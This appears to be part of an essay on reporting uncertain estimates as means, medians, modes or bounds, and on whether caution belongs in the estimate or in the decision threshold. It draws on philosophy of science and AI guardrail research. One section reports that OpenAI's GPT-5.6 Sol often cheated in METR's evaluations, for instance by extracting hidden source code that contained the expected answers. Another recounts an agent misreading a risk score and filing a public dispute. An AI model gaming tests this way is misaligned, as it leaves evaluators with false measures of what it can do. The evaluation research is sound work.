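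The mean is the relevant figure for a planner whose costs rise in proportion to the number of infections. It was well above the headline figure, and we can show this without knowing the whole distribution. The forecast gave a 10% chance of at least 4,950,000 infections, so the mean was at least 0.10 × 4,950,000 = 495,000, about twice the median.

The exact mean is much harder to estimate. The calculation that gave 1,729,000 stopped at the 95th percentile, and extending it to the 99th raised the result to 4,695,000. Nearly two-thirds of the larger figure came from the top 5% of the distribution. Few users had probably considered that range, since the site asked them to set only a median and the two quartiles.

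Scoring the forecasts wouldn't necessarily fix this. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that proper scoring rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in how heavy a distribution's tail is. Mixing a very small share of a heavy-tailed distribution into a forecast makes the forecast heavy-tailed too, but may barely change its expected score, like the thin spikes in Heinrich's proof about the mode. It can still change the mean a great deal. For example, a 0.1% chance that all eight billion people would catch monkeypox would add eight million infections to the mean.

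This is also one of the better arguments for showing the median. If 4% of users entered predictions 100 times higher than everyone else's, whether as a joke or by mistake, the mean would be about five times higher and the median would hardly move. *Metaculus and medians* accepts that this is a good reason for a site that wants sensible-looking headlines, but argues that users with outlying predictions sometimes know something, and that a better system would let users stake more on a prediction and lose heavily if they were wrong.

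One reader replied to the article in defense of the logarithmic scale. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so an outbreak that has infected about 90,000 people has gone through half the doublings it needs to infect all eight billion. A planner who wants to know how far an outbreak is likely to progress may find the median on that scale more useful than an average dominated by the worst cases. The reader added that an expected value would be silly for a question about when an early form of general AI would become public. The article's author agreed and said that the median matters much more than the mean for arrival dates.

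The author proposed showing both numbers on every question with a logarithmic scale. That would have helped here if the site had also shown where it cut off the tail.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Published figures can also differ for reasons unrelated to the choice of summary. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

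| Treatment of cheating | Point estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the intruder example, three summaries of one distribution gave different numbers. METR instead reported the same kind of estimate each time but changed the data behind it. A reader who knew which errors mattered most would still have to decide what the time horizon should measure. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, while counting it as success measures how well it gets a passing result by any means. Someone worried about a model breaking out of its test environment might reasonably care about the second measure.

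Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The largest figure, 270 hours, also has little support because it is far beyond the longest task. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its safety judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Relying on other evidence seems sensible, because one scoring decision changes the figure by a factor of more than 20.

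### Whether a published figure is a best guess or a bound

Readers can use a risk figure properly only if its label says what kind of number it is. A best guess may be too high or too low, while a bound is meant to be wrong in only one direction. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, gives a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a "point estimate" of 2 hours 42 minutes (162 minutes), so readers can tell which number is the best guess and which is the upper end of the range.

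Calling a number a "point estimate" still leaves open whether it is a mode, a median or a mean. Here, 162 is the midpoint of the range from 75 to 350 on a logarithmic scale (the square root of 75 × 350), so it would be the median if the uncertainty were lognormal.

Readers can easily confuse a bound with a best guess, as with two figures from late 2026. Both estimate how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than before, which matters for safety because AI systems that speed up their own development could become hard to control. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary, notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times. About six weeks later, METR published a central estimate of about 2 times, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto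 freno a la IA* (2026).

These statements don't show a rise from 1.5 to 2, since a true value of 2 fits both. A lower bound like 1.5 can show that a risk is serious, but a reader would need an upper bound for reassurance, because the true value may be far higher than 1.5.

When a figure comes with a range but isn't clearly labeled as a mean, median or mode, the width of the range shows roughly how much the choice among them could matter. If the range runs from L to U and covers the central 95% of a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of the logarithm is s = ln(U/L)/3.92. The mean is then exp(s²/2) times the median and exp(3s²/2) times the mode.

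| Estimate | Range | Mean ÷ median | Mean ÷ mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speedup on its own benchmark index | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max time horizon | 75 to 350 minutes | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 time horizon | 5 to 66 hours | 1.24 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol time horizon, cheating discarded | 13 to 11,400 hours | 4.5 | 88 |

Lee (2026) reports the Opus 4.6 range in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and points out that readers had to hover over a dot on METR's chart to see it. The headline figure was 12 hours.

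These ratios are only a rough guide. A confidence interval describes how an estimation method performs over repeated samples and isn't strictly a posterior distribution. The lognormal shape also fits some of the estimates badly. The midpoint of the last range on a logarithmic scale is about 385 hours, while METR's point estimate was 71 hours. Failing to say which summary is reported would hardly matter for the speedup, because all three round to about 2, but for the last row that information could matter more than the number itself.

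## Whether a reporter should build caution into the estimate

When missing a machine is costly, a monitoring system could raise the number it reports, or it could report its probabilities and let the operator decide how careful to be. Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s about the same choice faced by scientists.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave the weighing of errors to other people, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

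Under the threshold rule for actions, if wrongly accepting the claim about the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it only above a probability of 0.999. If the ratio for the claim about the buckles is 4 to 1, the threshold is 0.80. So if both claims have a probability of 0.95, the scientist should accept the one about the buckles but not the one about the drug.

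Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously asked. He thought objectivity required scientists to be open and precise about the value judgements they made, so his argument gives little support to a system that reports a higher number without saying so.

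Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That may be probable enough for a veterinarian inoculating monkeys but not for a physician inoculating children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will use the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore serve one of them badly. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give both users the probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each.

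Rudner had anticipated the first of these. He argued that reporting that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p, and that this requires a value judgement too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted this among the most serious objections to his own view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice and looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

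Rudner's rejoinder is partly right about the monitoring system. The system has to stop reading logs at some point, and different ways of asking it can produce different tables, so somebody has to choose one. High stakes are a good reason to read more logs first, but not to shift the estimate in either direction, for example by raising the probability of ten machines from 0.20 to 0.30. A coherent reasoner expects further evidence, on average, to leave the probability where it is.

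Later philosophers have defended Rudner's conclusion on other grounds. Douglas supports it in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but repairs it for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by generalizing his assumption about the form their reports must take. The form of a report can force a judgement. If the monitor's display can show only green, amber or red, somebody has to decide whether a 0.20 chance of ten machines is amber or red, and that depends on the consequences of being wrong. The problem largely goes away if the designer can add a number to the display.

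### Two users of the same report

The intruder example can have two users as well. Suppose the company's security lead has to isolate machines before the intruder reaches customer data, and missing a machine costs nine times as much as isolating a clean one. The support manager has to book technicians to repair the machines, and one booking too few costs the same as one too many. By the quantile rule, the best report is 10 for the security lead and 1 for the support manager. These are the expected costs, in units of one unnecessary isolation or booking:

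| Report | Security lead (9 to 1) | Support manager (equal costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.75 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 19.75 | **2.55** |
| 2 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 14.25 | 3.05 |
| 10 | **7.25** | 7.25 |

No single number suits both users. Each user's best report nearly triples the other's expected cost. Compared with their own best reports, a compromise of 3 raises the support manager's expected cost by only 20% but almost doubles the security lead's.

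If both must receive the same number and a unit of cost matters equally to each, the lowest total cost is 14.50, from reporting 10. Giving each a separate number lowers the total to 9.80. The best shared number also depends on who receives it. With two support managers instead of one, it drops from 10 to 3, although nothing about the intruder has changed.

The system and the person using its estimate can also both add caution. Suppose the security lead has found that best guesses about intruders tend to be too low, and so triples them. If the system reports 10 with caution already included, the security lead isolates 30 machines, although the intruder can't control more than ten. The expected cost is 27.25, which is worse than the 24.75 from taking a report of 0 at face value. Each precaution was sensible on its own, but the security lead couldn't tell that the system had already taken one.

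### Whether a biased estimate is still an estimate

One can reasonably argue that 10 is the system's real estimate. Any single number implies a loss function, so the mean is no more neutral than a high quantile. If the security lead is going to act on 10, insisting that the real estimate is some other number may seem pointless.

Building caution into the probabilities causes trouble when the evidence changes. Suppose the system raised the probability that the intruder controls ten machines to 0.55 and scaled the other probabilities down. The median of the altered table is 10, so the system seems suitably careful. A check of the password records then gives a result that is a quarter as likely if the intruder controls ten machines as it is otherwise.

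This result lowers the probability of ten machines from 0.20 to about 0.06 in the original table, and the best report for the security lead falls to 3. In the altered table, the probability falls from 0.55 to about 0.23, and the median falls to 1. The system is now less cautious than the security lead needs, because the exaggeration was the right size only for the earlier evidence.

The harm from each kind of error can change too. If the company moves its customer data offline overnight, a missed machine may be no worse than a false alarm. A system that kept the original table can then report 1, but a person who wrote down only "10" can't recover that estimate.

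So a reporter should set the probabilities without considering how harmful each error would be, then take that harm into account when summarising them for a particular decision. Belief distortion breaks this rule by letting the harm change the probabilities. A reporter who follows the rule can still mislead people by giving a cautious number without labelling it, because they may read it as a statement of belief.

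### What an unqualified best guess conveys

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) offer a theory of what people normally mean by a guess. In their example, a student has a 38% chance of choosing Yale for law school, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Yale or Stanford" sounds odd, and so does "not Yale", even though it is 62% likely to be true.

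They explain this as a trade-off between being right and being informative. The expected value of a guess is

P × J^R,

where P is the probability that the guess is true, R is the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser values informativeness. A false guess is worth nothing. In the intruder example, with the five possible numbers as the answers, the best guesses are:

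| Value placed on informativeness (J) | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 10 |
| 1.7 to 2.5 | 0, 1, 2 or 10 |
| 2.5 to 3.1 | 0, 10 or one of the numbers 1 and 2 |
| 3.1 to 7.6 | 0 or 10 |
| Above 7.6 | 0 |

If a guess includes one answer, it must also include every more probable answer, because swapping in a more probable one raises P and leaves R the same. A guess of a single number must therefore be a mode. On this theory, somebody who hears "my best guess is ten" can reasonably infer that ten is the most probable number, even though "none" is twice as probable. This is a reason to label a cautious number as cautious. It is not a reason to always report the mode, because the security lead would learn far more from "none or ten", which is only three words, than from "none".

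The theory suits guesses about law schools better than guesses about numbers of machines, because it gives no credit for near misses. Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately set aside the idea that some false guesses are closer to the truth than others. The theory therefore counts the median, 1, as a bad guess, although that is the support manager's best report. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) gives a simpler account of the same trade-off, which doesn't treat a guess as a decision that maximizes expected value.

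The modes for two related questions can also sound contradictory. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that two plausible requirements conflict: a best guess should be the most probable answer, and guesses about related questions should agree. The monitoring system's modes are 0 for the number of machines the intruder controls and "yes" for whether the intruder controls any. These guesses disagree, and an operator who heard only them would think the system had made a mistake.

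### Four ways to report the same table

With five possible values, the system could print the whole table. Most quantities have too many values for that, so the choice of a shorter format matters. Suppose the company would shut down its network if the intruder controlled five or more machines. The table shows what each reader could recover from four reports.

| Report | Security lead's best number | Support manager's best number | Chance of five or more machines |
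|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | No | No | No |
| "Median: 1" | No | Yes, 1 | No |
| "Median: 1. 75% quantile: 3. 90% quantile: 10. Chance of five or more: 20%" | Yes, 10 | Yes, 1 | Yes, 20% |
| "Upper bound: 10, with at least 90% confidence" | Yes, 10 | No | No |

The bare mode is the weakest of the four, because a reader can't even tell that it is a mode. An AI agent can misread a bare number just as a person can. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that was about to file a public dispute to get a video restored. The agent consulted a risk-prediction tool, which returned a score of 0.0 with advice to think of a safer action itself. The agent took the score to mean that all the conditions for filing had been met, and went ahead. This is only one case, but it shows that a reader can mistake a low risk score for the answer to a different question.

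Stating which summary an estimate is, such as the mean, helps readers whose loss function that summary fits. When the quantity can't be negative, a mean also gives an upper limit on the chance of a bad outcome. If the mean is 2.75 machines, the chance of five or more can't exceed 2.75/5, or 55%, though that limit isn't very useful when the real figure is 20%.

The report with quantiles also works for people the system knows nothing about. If missing a machine costs someone one and a half times as much as a false alarm, their best number is 2, which isn't in the report, but using either the median or the 75% quantile instead raises their expected cost by no more than about 7%. The report needs to give the chance of crossing the danger threshold separately, because a reader could tell from the quantiles only that the chance of five or more machines is between 10% and 25%.

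This format relies on accurate quantiles, but when people are asked for a range that should contain the truth with a stated probability, they almost always make it too narrow. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people may be trading accuracy for informativeness here too, and so need not be overconfident. Whether or not a language model has the same habit, an operator should check over many cases that the truth exceeds the stated 90% quantile no more than about 10% of the time.

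### Calculating a cautious bound on harm

A labelled bound is useful only if there is a sound way to calculate it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for guardrails, which are checks that block an AI agent's action if the chance of harm is too high. They start from the premise that several theories about the world may fit the data but imply different chances of harm.

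They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates can drown out the member who is right. The highest estimate never understates the risk, but using it lets the least sensible member block everything. They therefore look for a theory that is cautious but still plausible given the data.

Suppose an agent wants to reconnect a server to the network, and three theories remain:

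| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The server is clean | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| It has dormant malware | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| The intruder is waiting for it | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.036. One version of the method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its chance of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's chance of harm as the bound. The products here are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.03, so the bound is 0.60. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this bound is never below the true chance of harm. Their proof requires the observations to be independent draws from one unchanging process, and the true theory to have had a nonzero probability from the start. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

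Another version allows the process to change over time. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is 0.1, it keeps the first two theories and the bound is 0.02. If α is 0.04, it keeps all three and the bound rises to 0.60.

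In this version, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability. This can require a very small α. With 1,024 theories that start out equally probable and δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 0.00005, which keeps even very improbable theories on the list.

An experiment in the same work shows how such caution can reduce reward. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the game "exploded" if a reward went above a limit. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were common. At large α, the estimates were usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of harm. The method still overestimated harm more often than the theory required, but mostly for less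 dangerous actions.

With a strict enough limit, a guardrail that used the plain average also had no deaths. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a cautious estimate works better than the plain average with a strict limit.

The bound and the average also suit different decision rules. If harm is ten times as bad as leaving the server offline unnecessarily, the agent should keep it offline only when the chance of harm is above 0.091. The average of 0.036 is below that threshold, so the agent should reconnect the server. A user who mistook the bound of 0.60 for the chance of harm would keep it offline, counting caution in both the estimate and the threshold. The bound suits a rule such as a regulator's requirement that the true chance of harm stay below 5% with high confidence.

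Jeffrey had objected to a more extreme form of caution, the minimax rule, which minimizes the worst possible cost and ignores the probabilities. Under this rule, the support manager would book five repairs even if the system were 99% sure that the network was untouched, because an estimate of five can never be off by more than five. He granted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when. Restricting the worst case to plausible theories answers part of this objection, but somebody still has to choose α, and that choice can move the bound from 0.02 to 0.60.

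### Moving the caution into the threshold

Later work on the same programme separates the estimate from the caution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that keeps a posterior distribution over competing theories, because a system that commits to one explanation can be wrong and overconfident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The predictor is meant to report the posterior probability honestly, meaning that its answer is determined by the prior, the model and the data, not by the effects of giving it.

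The caution is in a separate guardrail, which withholds the answer if acting would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with abstaining. Raising the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, for example, roughly triples the odds. The design also allows a margin for errors in the predictor. If the limit is 5% and the predictor may be off by one percentage point, the system should act only when the prediction is below 4%.

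This applies Jeffrey's division of labour to software. Users for whom errors have different consequences can set different thresholds for the same predictor, and an auditor can inspect the threshold and the prediction separately.

It also gives up the 2024 bound's aim of covering the true chance of harm. The 2026 safety argument instead relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, which can be wrong if the data contain too little about a hazard. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes of that kind from their guarantee. They also give only requirements for some parts of the system, such as the step that separates facts from things people have only claimed.

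The design also needs probabilities that agree with one another. A predictor can estimate the chance of an event directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should match. Suppose a model directly gives a 20% chance of ten machines. It also gives a 30% chance that the intruder has the administrator's password, and puts the chance of ten machines at 80% with the password and 1% without it. Averaging gives 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 25%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier models pass this kind of test without special training, and notes earlier findings that language models break even simpler rules of probability. When the two answers differ, somebody has to choose which to report, as Rudner's rejoinder implies.

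### When a bare cautious number is reasonable

A person responding to an alarm at three in the morning may have only a few seconds to act, and the intruder may be spreading while they read quantiles. Some software can accept only one number. In such cases it makes sense for the system to do the weighing itself, which was Jeffrey's other way to resolve the conflict between the physician and the veterinarian.

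This works only if the system knows whose costs it is using. If the security lead is the only reader, 10 is the right number. If the reader might be either user, the quantile rule still applies, with the costs averaged over the possible readers. In this example, 10 is best as long as the chance that the reader is the security lead is above 3 in 8.

Building caution into the number also works only if nobody passes it on. Once somebody copies it into an incident report, it can reach the support manager, who will book too many technicians, or another cautious person, who will add a margin. Repeating the number also causes a problem. In 100 alarms with the same probabilities, about 80 would involve three machines or fewer, and a user who saw "10" every time would probably start to ignore it.

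Most of these problems come from presenting a decision as an estimate. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that the decision lies in choosing an action, not in accepting a hypothesis. The system could therefore tell the security lead to "isolate ten machines" instead of saying that the intruder controls ten. The instruction is just as quick to read, and nobody would mistake it for the most probable number. The full table can go in the log for anyone to read in the morning.
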